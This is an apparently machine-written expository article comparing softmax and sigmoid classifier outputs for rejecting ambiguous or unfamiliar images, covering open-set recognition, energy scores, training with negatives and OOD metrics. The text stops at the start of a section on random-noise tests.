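# Sigmoid outputs and abstention on ambiguous or unfamiliar images in autonomous driving and security monitoring

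## How a classifier scores an image, and how it can abstain

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class from a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on large collections of pictures that people have labelled. A classifier in a driver-assistance system might have three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist. No list covers everything, so the camera will eventually record something that fits none of the three classes, such as a mattress that has fallen off a van.

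A classifier's output for the mattress depends partly on its final calculation. Most classifiers end in a function called softmax, which produces class scores that sum to 1. The alternative is a separate sigmoid function for each class. Each score is still between 0 and 1, but the scores have no fixed sum, so all of them can be low at once. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, argue that this might matter because a softmax classifier has to pick a class whatever the input is, while sigmoid scores that all stay low give the system an explicit way to reject an input. They call the sigmoid only a "potentially more suitable choice", which is weaker than the general claim that low scores for every class let a system reject images unrelated to its classes.

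A vehicle acts on the classifier's output within a fraction of a second, so a wrong label can cause a needless emergency stop or prevent a necessary one. A security camera mostly films people and objects that nobody is looking for, and each mislabeling can lead a guard or police officer to confront someone.

### Logits, softmax and sigmoid

The layers of a neural network first convert the pixels into a list of numbers, the features. For each class, the network then multiplies the features by a set of weights that it learned for that class, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the logit of the class, a raw number that can take any value, positive or negative. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty*, set out both ways of turning logits into scores. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax score of class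 k is

$$\text{softmax}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

and its sigmoid score is

$$\text{sigmoid}_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

A class's softmax score depends on the logits of all the classes, while its sigmoid score depends only on its own logit. A logit of 0 gives a sigmoid score of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a logit of −2.2 gives about 0.1. Both functions preserve the order of the logits, so on the same logits they always put the same class first, but the size of the winning score means something different in each. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (Jang and Kim, 2021) describes softmax as a measure of how likely one known class is relative to the other known classes, which fits the formula.

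Suppose the photo of the mattress produces logits of −2 for car, −3 for pedestrian and −4 for cyclist. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any logits. The right half of the table shows the results when every logit is 6 higher.

| Class | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid | Logit + 6 | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
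| Pedestrian | −3 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Cyclist | −4 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.88 |

Adding 6 to every logit leaves the softmax scores unchanged. It multiplies each exponential by e⁶, and this factor cancels because it appears in every term of the fraction. Softmax scores therefore depend only on the differences between logits, so a class whose logit is 1 higher than another's always gets a score e ≈ 2.7 times as large. Sigmoid scores also depend on the overall level of the logits. They amount to "none of these" in the left half of the table and show a strong match for all three classes in the right half.

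Softmax and sigmoid scores differ more when every logit is negative but one is much higher than the rest. With logits of −2, −8 and −9, the softmax score for car is 0.997 and the sigmoid score is 0.12. Lowering the logits of the other classes shrinks the softmax denominator, which raises the score of the favoured class even though its own logit has not changed. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports this effect in artificial "fooling" images, which people can't recognise as anything but a network classifies with great confidence.

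However, the sigmoid formula doesn't guarantee that a mattress gets low logits. A network could also produce the outputs in the right half of the table, where the sigmoid classifier does worse than the softmax one, with a score of 0.98 for car. Which half describes a real network depends on its training, especially on its negatives, the training images whose correct answer is "none of the classes". *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection* (2021) cites a series of earlier experiments to support the view that softmax and sigmoid outputs both seem inadequate for objects that fit none of the training classes.

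### Turning scores into an answer or an abstention

To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold for each class, and the system does not report a class whose score falls below it. If every score is below its threshold, the result is an all-low output, and the system can abstain, meaning that it names no class for the image. *DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) describes this rule for a text classifier, which rejects a document if every sigmoid score is below the threshold for its class and otherwise returns the class with the highest score. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a system following this rule abstains on the mattress with scores of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, but classifies the mattress with scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.88 as a car.

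The threshold need not be 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0, where the sigmoid curve is steepest. Shu and colleagues argue that examples from unseen classes can easily score above 0.5 but below the cluster of genuine examples. They therefore set a separate threshold for each class, at three standard deviations below a perfect score of 1 or at 0.5, whichever is higher. If the scores of a class's genuine training examples spread around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold for that class is 0.7.

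Softmax classifiers can abstain too. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) gives a rule that works with any confidence score S(x). The classifier accepts its prediction for an image x if S(x) ≥ t and rejects it otherwise. S(x) can be the highest softmax score. With a threshold of 0.7, a softmax classifier would abstain on the mattress in both halves of the table, where the highest score is 0.67.

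Softmax scores cannot show that an image matches every class poorly. They can indicate doubt only by being spread across classes. Because the scores for K classes sum to 1, their average is 1/K, and the largest score can never be below that. With three classes, the minimum top score is 0.33, so a rule to abstain when the top score is below 0.3 would never trigger. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is 0.001, but every score can be tiny only if hundreds of classes match about equally well. An image that resembles one class slightly more than the rest, and none of them much, does not produce this spread, so its scores don't reveal the poor match.

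When a system looks for only one class, such as a camera that detects only guns, the choice between softmax and sigmoid mostly disappears. Softmax over a single class divides a number by itself, so it returns 1 for every image. Developers can add a second class for "no gun", but softmax over two classes reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, as *A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness* (2020) notes. A sigmoid is already the usual output for such a detector, so there is no reason to call it a safety feature.

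Teaching notes from Willamette University give the standard advice to use sigmoid outputs when the labels are independent yes-or-no attributes, and softmax when exactly one of several classes is correct, because the right answers are then not independent. A road user is normally a car or a pedestrian and not both, which makes softmax a reasonable default. But softmax assumes that one of the classes is correct, and this assumption fails if the object is a mattress and the only classes are car and pedestrian.

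### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

A system might have good reason to abstain on several sorts of picture, and they do not produce the same pattern of scores.

An ambiguous image fits two or more known classes, so informed people could label it differently. Some annotators would label a person walking a bicycle across the road, one foot on the pedal, as a pedestrian, and others would label them as a cyclist. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) uses a picture halfway between an apple and an orange, for which the right output is 50% for each. A tiny change to the pixels can then raise the probability of "apple" to 51%, and the classifier returns "apple" for something that is not really an apple. As one remedy, the paper considers discarding any sample for which no class has a high enough probability.

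An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is of a kind absent from the training data. For classification, *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* defines it as an image whose true class is not among the training classes. A pedestrian in thick fog is hard to classify but is not OOD in this sense, because "pedestrian" is a training class. Researchers separate near-OOD images, which resemble a known class, from far-OOD images, which do not, though there is no sharp line between them. Li and Shelhamer test both against ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. Their near-OOD images include garlic bread, a class that ImageNet lacks but that looks something like its hot dogs. Their far-OOD images are close-ups of textures, such as cracked mud or a porous sponge, with no object in them. On the road, a person on an electric scooter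 is near-OOD for a classifier trained only on cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and a mattress is much less like those classes.

Irrelevant images are a looser category. Empty asphalt is irrelevant to all three classes, but it may be familiar to the classifier because the developers included thousands of such pictures among the negatives. Low scores for asphalt on every class are therefore little evidence of how the classifier will score a mattress.

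Softmax can give an ambiguous image and an unfamiliar one identical scores. If the person with the bicycle gets logits of −5 for car and 2 each for pedestrian and cyclist, the softmax scores are roughly 0, 0.5 and 0.5. An unfamiliar object with logits of −11, −4 and −4 gets the same softmax scores, because the differences between the logits are the same. The sigmoid scores for pedestrian and cyclist are 0.88 each in the first case and 0.02 each in the second, so a system could use them to tell the two apart. These logits are invented, however, and real networks may not separate the cases as clearly.

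The rule in *DOC* abstains only when every score is low. Given two scores of about 0.88, it returns the class with the slightly higher one. Low scores for every class are a natural sign that an image is unfamiliar or irrelevant, but a much less natural sign that it is ambiguous. To catch ambiguity, a system needs another test, such as a minimum gap between the two highest scores. Jang and Kim instead treat high scores for several classes as a hint that the image belongs to an unknown class, which would be wrong in this example.

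### Two measures of how well the scores separate

Researchers who compare ways of detecting OOD images seldom report a single accuracy figure, because accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common OOD images are. If one image in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts every image is 99% accurate. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed standard tests and measures for the problem, including the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random known image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

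Suppose three known images have top scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images have top scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one known and one OOD image, the known image scores higher in five (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, and calculating it doesn't require a threshold.

An installed system needs a threshold, and the FPR95 measures performance at one setting. It is the share of OOD images that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so a lower value is better. For example, suppose an engineer tests 100 known and 100 OOD images and lowers the threshold until 95 of the known images pass. If 40 of the OOD images also pass, the FPR95 is 40%.

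The two measures can disagree. *TriScore* (2026) reports results for a detector that uses only the highest softmax score, with unknown images taken from classes held out of the training data. On a split of small photographs called CIFAR-6, this detector has an AUROC of 85.5% but an FPR95 of 70.4%, so it accepts about seven in ten unknown images as known. On another split, CIFAR-50, the AUROC is worse, at 80.5%, but the FPR95 is better, at 54.9%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can be high even when a group of unknown images scores as high as the known ones.

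Neither measure reflects how rare OOD images are in use. If one image in 1,000 is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images makes the system abstain on about 50 known images for every OOD image it meets. With an FPR95 of 40%, it would still accept 40% of the OOD images.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also show why scores should not be taken at face value. They trained a softmax classifier on handwritten digits and fed it random noise. The top score averaged 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Yet genuine digits tended to score higher still, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. A badly inflated score can therefore still rank images usefully, provided that whoever sets the threshold accounts for the inflation. Sigmoid outputs are an advantage only if they separate familiar from unfamiliar images better, not merely if they produce lower scores.

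### Where the idea came from

Neural networks have been able to decline to answer since nearly the start of their practical use on images. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a network that read digits from zip codes on real envelopes. It had one output unit per digit, with a training target of +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine, so the outputs did not have to sum to a fixed total. The system accepted an answer only if the strongest output was above one threshold, the second strongest was below another, and the gap between them exceeded a third. Without rejections, the error rate on the full test set was 3.4%. Rejecting 5.7% of the images reduced it to 1%, though reaching the same error rate on the handwritten digits alone required rejecting 9%. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the thresholds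 using the test set, which makes the result look better than it should. Every test image was also supposed to be a digit, so the experiment provides evidence about smudged, badly cut and ambiguous digits but very little about pictures of something else.

In one-vs-all classification, a separate yes-or-no classifier is trained for each class to distinguish it from all the others. For a long time, this was a way to build a classifier for many classes from methods that could only handle two, rather than a way to abstain, and the system returned the class with the highest score. Many researchers thought it too crude, but Rifkin and Klautau (2004) argued in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* that it was as accurate as any other scheme, provided that the individual classifiers were well tuned. This suggests that a designer need not give up accuracy on known classes to get separate scores.

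The problem of unknown classes received a formal treatment in 2013, when Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, defined what has since become a field of its own. Open-set recognition means classifying known classes while rejecting inputs from classes never seen in training. One of their examples is security: a system that checks a face against a single claimed identity has to treat everyone else in the world as a potential impostor. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

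$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

If a classifier is trained on three classes, has to identify those three, and is tested only on them, its openness is 0. If it is tested on 50 classes, its openness is 66%.

Scheirer and colleagues objected mainly to the geometry of existing classifiers. The leading method of the time was the support vector machine, which in its linear form uses a flat boundary and assigns everything on one side of it to the class, however far away from any training example. Most of that region is what they call open space, where there is no evidence for any label. The same objection applies to the usual sigmoid output. Its logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the points where the score equals 0.5 also form a flat boundary, and the score keeps rising towards 1 as the features move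 away from it on the positive side. Giving each class a separate score removes the competition between classes, but it does not put a closed boundary around any of them.

Bendale and Boult brought open-set recognition to deep networks two years later. They found that softmax gives every class a low probability for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, measures how far an image's pattern of logits lies from the typical pattern of each class and moves part of the score to an "unknown" class. Shu and colleagues then used a simpler method, sigmoids with thresholds, and reported much better results than OpenMax on text. They believed the method would also work on images but did not test it.

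Later work on images followed the same intuition. Padhy and colleagues describe one-vs-all scores as a natural way to capture "none of the above". *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) notes that each sigmoid output can reject an unknown image independently of the rest. Jang and Kim gave each class its own small network ending in a sigmoid, but their final decision rule ignores the overall level of the scores. It takes the logit of a class and subtracts the average logit of the other classes. For the mattress, the result for car is −2 minus −3.5, or 1.5. Adding 6 to every logit gives 4 minus 2.5, which is still 1.5. The rule discards the information that separates a sigmoid from a softmax, yet in their own comparison of seven variants, per-class networks combined with this rule performed best in all but the least open setting. Some of the benefit of sigmoid outputs may therefore come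 from how they shape the network during training, and low scores for every class may contribute less than the usual explanation implies.

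## What training teaches the sigmoid scores

Whether a real network gives the mattress low scores depends on the weights it has learned. Many thousands of times during training, a program shows the network a labelled image, measures the error of its scores with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The loss determines which scores are ideal for the training images, but some other properties of the scores depend on chance.

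### The ideal scores for a training image

Developers usually train sigmoid outputs with a loss called binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If the correct class is k and s_j is the sigmoid score of class j, the loss for one image, in the form that Padhy and colleagues use, is

$$L = -\log s_k - \sum_{j \neq k} \log(1 - s_j)$$

The first term is small when the correct class scores close to 1, and the other terms are small when the wrong classes score close to 0. A photo of a car with scores of 0.9 for car, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for cyclist has a loss of 0.43. If the score for car were 0.1 instead, the loss would be 2.63.

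People don't always give similar images the same label. Let P be the share of images like x that carry the label "pedestrian". Averaged over those images, the part of the loss that depends on the pedestrian score s is

$$-P \log s - (1-P)\log(1-s)$$

The slope of this expression is −P/s + (1−P)/(1−s), which is 0 only when s = P. The ideal score for each class is therefore the probability of that class given the image, P(class | image). If six in ten annotators label the person walking a bicycle as a pedestrian and the other four label them as a cyclist, the ideal scores are 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.4 for cyclist and 0 for car.

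When every training image has exactly one label, these probabilities add up to 1, so the ideal sigmoid scores do too. This follows from the labels, not from the sigmoid formula. A softmax classifier normally trains on a simpler loss, −log of the correct class's score, and its ideal scores are the same probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both classifiers would return 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the person with the bicycle.

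When each training image has a single label, the ideal sigmoid scores for an ambiguous image sum to 1. The scores of 0.88 for both pedestrian and cyclist in the earlier invented example sum to 1.76, so a network trained on single labels is far from its optimum when it produces them. Two high scores are ideal only if annotators may tick both classes. Scores near 0 for every class are never ideal for a training image either, because when the scores sum to 1, the highest must be at least 1 divided by the number of classes, as in softmax.

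### Scores outside the training data

The loss is an average over the training images, so kinds of image that never appear among them don't affect it. If no training image shows a mattress, the network can score one at 0.98 or 0.02 for car without changing the loss. If it scores the mattress low for every class, it is extrapolating from images of other things. Sigmoid scores can all be low at once, which is the "none of the above" answer that Padhy and colleagues expect from one-vs-all scores, but the loss doesn't train the network to give that answer unless the training set includes images that belong to none of the classes.

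There is still reason to hope that sigmoid scores will be low on unfamiliar images, because each output trains mostly on "no" examples. A photo of a car is a "no" example for every output except car, so with 100 equally common classes, each output sees 99 "no" examples for every "yes". Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, argue that sigmoid outputs also learn more from these examples than softmax outputs do. Softmax can lower a wrong class's score by raising other logits, leaving that class's own logit almost unchanged, whereas a sigmoid score falls only if its own logit falls.

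A network might give a car photo logits of 10 for car and 2 each for pedestrian and cyclist. Under both softmax and sigmoid losses, training pushes down a wrong class's logit with a force equal to that class's score. The softmax score for pedestrian is about 0.0003, so training barely changes that logit. The sigmoid score is 0.88, so the push is about 2,600 times as strong. The sigmoid network therefore has to learn features that distinguish a car from a pedestrian, and some of those features may also distinguish a mattress from a pedestrian.

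However, all of the "no" examples come from other known classes. The car output could learn to score low by recognising people and bicycles, so it might not score low on a picture of a mattress, which contains neither. Experiments are needed to find out how much the output relies on this. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, for instance, Shah (2026) found that sigmoid outputs trained without negatives separated unfamiliar pictures from diseased apple leaves better than softmax did.

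The extrapolation also depends on how the network calculates its logits. Padhy and colleagues tried replacing the usual weighted sum, which lets a score keep rising far from the training images, with a distance. Each class has a learned centre in the space of features, and if an image's features lie at distance d from that centre, its score is

$$s = \frac{2}{1 + e^{d}}$$

The score is 1 at a class's centre and about 0.09 at a distance of 3 in any direction. In a small two-dimensional example with ten classes, scores were high only near the training points. When the researchers applied softmax to the same kind of distances, confidence stayed uniform over regions that stretched to infinity, because softmax keeps only the differences between distances. The result required the sigmoid, but it also depended heavily on the use of distances. The method can still fail if the network gives a mattress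 features close to the centre for cars. The researchers also found it hard to train from scratch on ImageNet.

### The overall level of the logits

Binary cross-entropy does train the overall level of the logits, which the softmax loss ignores. If the logits are again −2, −3 and −4, but the photo's correct label is car, the softmax loss is 0.41, and it stays at 0.41 if every logit rises by 6. The binary cross-entropy is 2.19 for the original logits and 5.19 for the raised ones. When all three logits shift by the same amount, it is lowest, at about 1.12, after a rise of 2.2 to 0.2, −0.8 and −1.8, which gives sigmoid scores of 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14.

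Those three scores add up to 1 because training with binary cross-entropy pushes their sum toward 1. If a constant c is added to every logit, the slope of the loss with respect to c is the sum of the scores minus 1. Training therefore raises the overall level of the logits when the scores sum to less than 1 and lowers it when they sum to more. For the softmax loss, the slope is always 0.

The level in a softmax network is untrained but not random. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained an ordinary softmax network on handwritten digits and measured the magnitude of its feature vector. The average was 95 for digits and 32 for unknown test images. Feature vectors with larger magnitudes tend to produce larger logits, so the logits contain some information about familiarity, which softmax then removes.

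Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed reading that information directly. Their energy score for an image with logits z₁ to z_K is

$$E = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

Familiar images should have low energy, E, so it is easier to use −E, which should be high for them. For logits of −2, −3 and −4, −E is −1.59. Adding 6 to each logit raises −E by 6, to 4.41. The top softmax score doesn't change, because its logarithm is the largest logit minus −E, and both rise by 6. In one example, a softmax network gave a familiar photo a top score of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the values of −E were 11.19 and 7.11.

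To use the energy score, a developer computes −E from an existing softmax network, without retraining it, and chooses a threshold that accepts most known images. When all the logits are well below 0, each sigmoid score is nearly e^z, so the sum of the sigmoid scores is nearly e^(−E). For the mattress with low logits, the sum is 0.18 and e^(−E) is 0.20. A softmax network can therefore provide much the same signal as low sigmoid scores for every class.

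Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the density of the known images, or roughly how common images like a given one are. The softmax loss does not guarantee this, because adding a constant to all of an image's logits can give it any energy score without changing the loss. Their argument is more convincing as a description of what usually happens in training. A training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others by the same total amount. Because the largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials, −E normally rises for a known image that the network already classifies correctly. This side effect can be useful but is not dependable. The energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% in their main test on small photographs, but changed almost nothing on Shah's leaves.

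### Adding negatives to the training data

Developers can train the model toward low scores for every class by adding negatives, which are images labeled as containing none of the classes. For a negative, every term of the binary cross-entropy is −log(1 − s_j), where s_j is the score for class j, so the loss is lowest when all the scores are 0.

The ideal scores then depend on how common an image is in each part of the training data. Suppose that a share π of the training images are negatives, with density q(x), and the rest are known images, with density p(x). Among training images like x, the known ones have weight (1 − π)p(x) and the negatives have weight πq(x). Each known image still has one label and each negative has none. The ideal scores therefore sum to the fraction of images like x that are known:

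$$r(x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p(x) + \pi\, q(x)}$$

A class's ideal score for an image x is r, the probability that a training image like x is a known one, multiplied by the probability of that class among known images like x. The ideal scores for all the classes therefore add up to r. If half the training images are negatives and x is a tenth as common among known images as among negatives, r is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, so no class's ideal score can pass a threshold of 0.5.

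Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the same quantity and show that the share of negatives, π, does not affect how r ranks images, because r rises with p/q whatever π is. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so their ideal values stay the same too. But π does change r itself, so it can change which images pass a fixed threshold. For an image ten times as common among known images as among negatives, r is 0.91 when half the training data are negatives but only 0.09 when 99% are. A developer who adds many negative images of empty asphalt without adjusting the threshold could make the system abstain on real pedestrians. Object detectors routinely face this imbalance because they train on many background regions.

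Where p and q are both 0, r is 0/0 and the formula gives no ideal score. This happens for a mattress if neither the known images nor the negatives include anything like one. The network then extrapolates, as it did without negatives, although it now has examples on both sides to extrapolate from.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend negatives that cover every possible input, so that r is always defined. Uniform random noise does this, because it gives every arrangement of pixels the same density. With q constant, r ranks images only by p, their density among the known images. But photographs of road users are easy to tell from static, and a network may learn to do so without learning anything useful about mattresses. The researchers suggest this as one reason why detectors that estimate the density of known images directly perform poorly. Their calculations also assume unlimited training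 data. A real network trains on a limited sample, and how it generalizes beyond that sample depends on its design.

### A "none" class gives softmax the same optimum

A softmax classifier can learn from the same negatives if its developers give it an extra output for "none". Its ideal score for "none" is 1 − r, and its ideal scores for the known classes equal the sigmoid classifier's. With r at 0.09, "none" gets 0.91 and the three road users share the remaining 0.09. A fair test therefore trains both classifiers with the negatives. If only the sigmoid classifier is trained with them and it performs better, the result is not evidence for the sigmoid.

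Softmax can even produce low scores for every known class without a trained "none" output. Dhamija and colleagues describe a method that Matan and colleagues published in 1990, which adds a fixed term to the softmax denominator, as if there were one more class whose logit never changed. With that logit fixed at 0, the mattress logits of −2, −3 and −4 give scores of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and 0.83 for "none of the above". A sigmoid is the same construction for a single class, since

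$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + e^{0}}$$

A model can score every class low because of this fixed reference point, and a separate function for each class is only one way to provide it.

Two classifiers with the same optimum can still differ after training. Dhamija and colleagues object that a "none" class requires the network to gather all negatives into one region of the feature space. Asphalt, tree trunks and shop windows have little in common except that they are not road users. Sigmoid outputs require only that each negative fall on the "no" side of every class's boundary. This plausibly makes it easier for a sigmoid network to learn from negatives, though it doesn't change what the network would ideally learn.

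### Training with negatives but no extra class

Outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keeps an ordinary softmax classifier and trains it to give negatives equal scores for all K classes. It adds this term to the loss for each negative, multiplied by a weight that the researchers set at 0.5 for images:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\left(\log \text{softmax}_1 + \dots + \log \text{softmax}_K\right)$$

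For the small photographs, the negatives came from a collection of 80 million web pictures. Most of the image classifiers had already finished normal training and needed only ten more passes through the known images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal softmax score for class k is then r × P(k | x, known) + (1 − r)/K. As r falls to 0, all the scores approach 1/K, which is the softmax equivalent of an all-low output. With only two classes, softmax scores can fail to distinguish an evenly ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one, since both ideally get 0.5 for each class. Sigmoid scores trained with the same negatives ideally sum to 1 for the ambiguous image and 0 for the unfamiliar one.

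Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a classifier with sigmoid-style outputs to lower all its scores on negatives. This raised its average AUROC on small photographs from 88.8% to 97.1%, slightly below that of their softmax version.

The entropic open-set loss, which Dhamija and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses the same term for negatives. They noticed that it leaves the level of the logits free. Logits of 4, 4 and 4 satisfy it as well as logits of 0, 0 and 0. Their second loss, objectosphere, adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector F, again multiplied by a weight:

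$$\begin{cases} \max(\xi - \|F\|,\, 0)^2 & \text{for known images} \\ \|F\|^2 & \text{for negatives} \end{cases}$$

The loss penalizes a known image if its feature vector is shorter than a chosen length ξ, and a negative image if its vector has any length above 0. If the final layer adds no constants, a zero vector makes every logit 0 and every softmax score 1/K for K classes. In the digit experiment, this loss reduced the average length for unknown images from 32 to about 2, while the average for digits was 77. A developer could not simply switch such a network to sigmoid outputs and expect low scores for unknown images, because a logit of 0 gives a sigmoid score of 0.5.

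Liu and colleagues have a training method of their own, energy fine-tuning. It penalises known images whose energy is above one limit, m_in, and negatives whose energy is below another, m_out. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that at the optimum

$$-E = r\,(m_{out} - m_{in}) - m_{out}$$

so −E rises in a straight line with r. The softmax scores remain the ordinary class probabilities for known images. In effect, the method trains the level that the softmax loss ignores and uses it to report familiarity, while the differences between logits identify the class.

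The quasibinary classifier is a hybrid of softmax and sigmoid. Liao, Gavves and colleagues, in *Quasibinary Classifier for Images with Zero and Multiple Labels*, replace the softmax denominator, which is different for each image, with a constant C shared by all classes and all images:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{C}$$

The scores for an image should sum to its number of labels, which is 1 for a photo of a car and 0 for a negative. Enforcing this for each image would take a lot of computation, so during training the program sets C to make it true on average over a batch of images. A penalty discourages scores above 1, and a cap lowers any that still exceed 1 to 1. An image's scores sum to e^(−E)/C, so training this classifier also trains the energy, E. With enough data, its ideal scores are the same as those of sigmoid outputs trained with negatives.

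The quasibinary classifier is meant to be easier to train. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, ordinary sigmoid classifiers failed to converge on datasets with 200 and 1,000 classes, while the quasibinary version converged. The settings they used may partly explain the failures, given Rifkin and Klautau's condition that the individual classifiers be well tuned. In another test, they took 100 classes of small photographs, removed the labels from 40 and used those 40 as training negatives. The average top score on the unlabelled classes was 6.9% for the quasibinary classifier, 14.7% for sigmoid outputs and 59.8% for a softmax classifier trained towards equal scores. Because the unlabelled classes were also used in training, the test measures how well each method learns to answer "none" for classes it has seen, not how it treats unfamiliar ones.

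### What the methods estimate, and how much they differ

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind estimate combinations of two quantities. One is r, the probability that an image comes from the known data rather than the negatives. The other is the probability of each class if the image is known. The table compares the ideal results, with three known classes, for an image that has r = 0.09 and a 0.8 probability of being a car if it is known.

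| Training method | Ideal score for class k | Score for car |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid or softmax, no negatives | P(k given known) | 0.80 |
| Sigmoid with negatives | r × P(k given known) | 0.07 |
| Softmax with a "none" class | r × P(k given known) | 0.07 |
| Quasibinary with negatives | r × P(k given known) | 0.07 |
| Outlier exposure or entropic open-set loss | r × P(k given known) + (1 − r)/3 | 0.38 |
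| Energy fine-tuning | P(k given known), with r in the energy | 0.80 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared how several of these methods perform in practice by training them with the same network design, negatives and schedule. Over five combinations of datasets, an ordinary softmax classifier had an average FPR95 of 61%. Outlier exposure, a "none" class, and a classifier paired with a separate known-or-negative output each averaged between 18% and 20%. For an unknown situation, they recommend r multiplied by the top class probability as the safest score. Sigmoid outputs trained with negatives would ideally give this as their top score, though the experiments obtained it in other ways.

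Dhamija and colleagues found larger differences between methods. They set thresholds so that one unknown character in 1,000 passed as a digit, then measured the share of real digits that each network still accepted and identified correctly. The share was 44% for the network with a "none" class, 87% for the entropic open-set loss and 91% for objectosphere, although all three had trained on the same negatives. But these networks reduced each image to only two features so that the researchers could plot them. In a larger network trained on photographs, with one unknown image in 100 passing, the corresponding figures were 34%, 35% and 36%, compared with 23% for ordinary softmax. Multiplying the softmax score by the length of the feature vector raised the objectosphere result to 43%. The choice of loss can evidently matter, but most of these methods perform similarly in ordinary networks.

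Negatives can also improve scores from outputs that aren't trained on them directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with a softmax classifier that saw only known images and a separate output that distinguished known images from negatives. Both used the same features, so training on negatives also changed the softmax scores. Their average FPR95 fell from 53% to 29% with ten known classes but stayed at 67% with 100, so the effect is not reliable.

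### Which negatives to use

The choice of negatives probably matters more than the choice between these losses. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with handwritten letters as negatives also rejected photographs, but one trained with photographs did not learn to reject letters. Letters resemble digits, so the network had to learn features specific to digits, whereas almost any feature separates a digit from a photograph.

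The variety of negatives also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that going from 10 to 30 classes of negatives clearly improved detection, while going from 30 to 50 barely did. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures worked nearly as well as the larger sample they normally used. Known images distorted with noise were useless as negatives because the network memorised the noise pattern. Giving more weight to difficult negatives helped with the hardest unfamiliar images but made the network slightly worse at rejecting pure noise. A network can also learn to reject some images unlike its negatives. A classifier for house numbers trained with everyday photographs as negatives learned to reject emojis, which are very different from both.

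Training with negatives is least effective for images that resemble the known classes. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested their ten-class networks on images from similar classes, the methods trained with negatives had FPR95 values between 54% and 78%, while ordinary softmax had 60%. Developers of a road-user classifier can easily collect pictures of asphalt and sky, but these look as unlike road users as photographs look unlike digits. To get low scores for a person on an electric scooter, they would probably need negatives that look like pedestrians and cyclists, such as statues, mannequins and people on advertising posters. They would also have to decide whether they want the classifier to answer "none of the classes" for the person on the scooter.

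## Measured comparisons of sigmoid and softmax outputs on unfamiliar images

The training loss doesn't determine how a sigmoid network trained without negatives will score an unfamiliar object such as a mattress, so researchers have had to measure it. The most informative experiments compare two copies of a network that are trained on the same images and differ only in the output layer and its loss.

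### Random noise

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy ran an early test of this kind in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They used the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would put in none of the training categories. They argued that separate yes-or-no outputs should all be near zero for such an input, while softmax should give every class about the same score. To test classifiers trained on small images of handwritten digits, they generated 10,000 images of random noise of the same size and counted any class score above 0.5 as an error.

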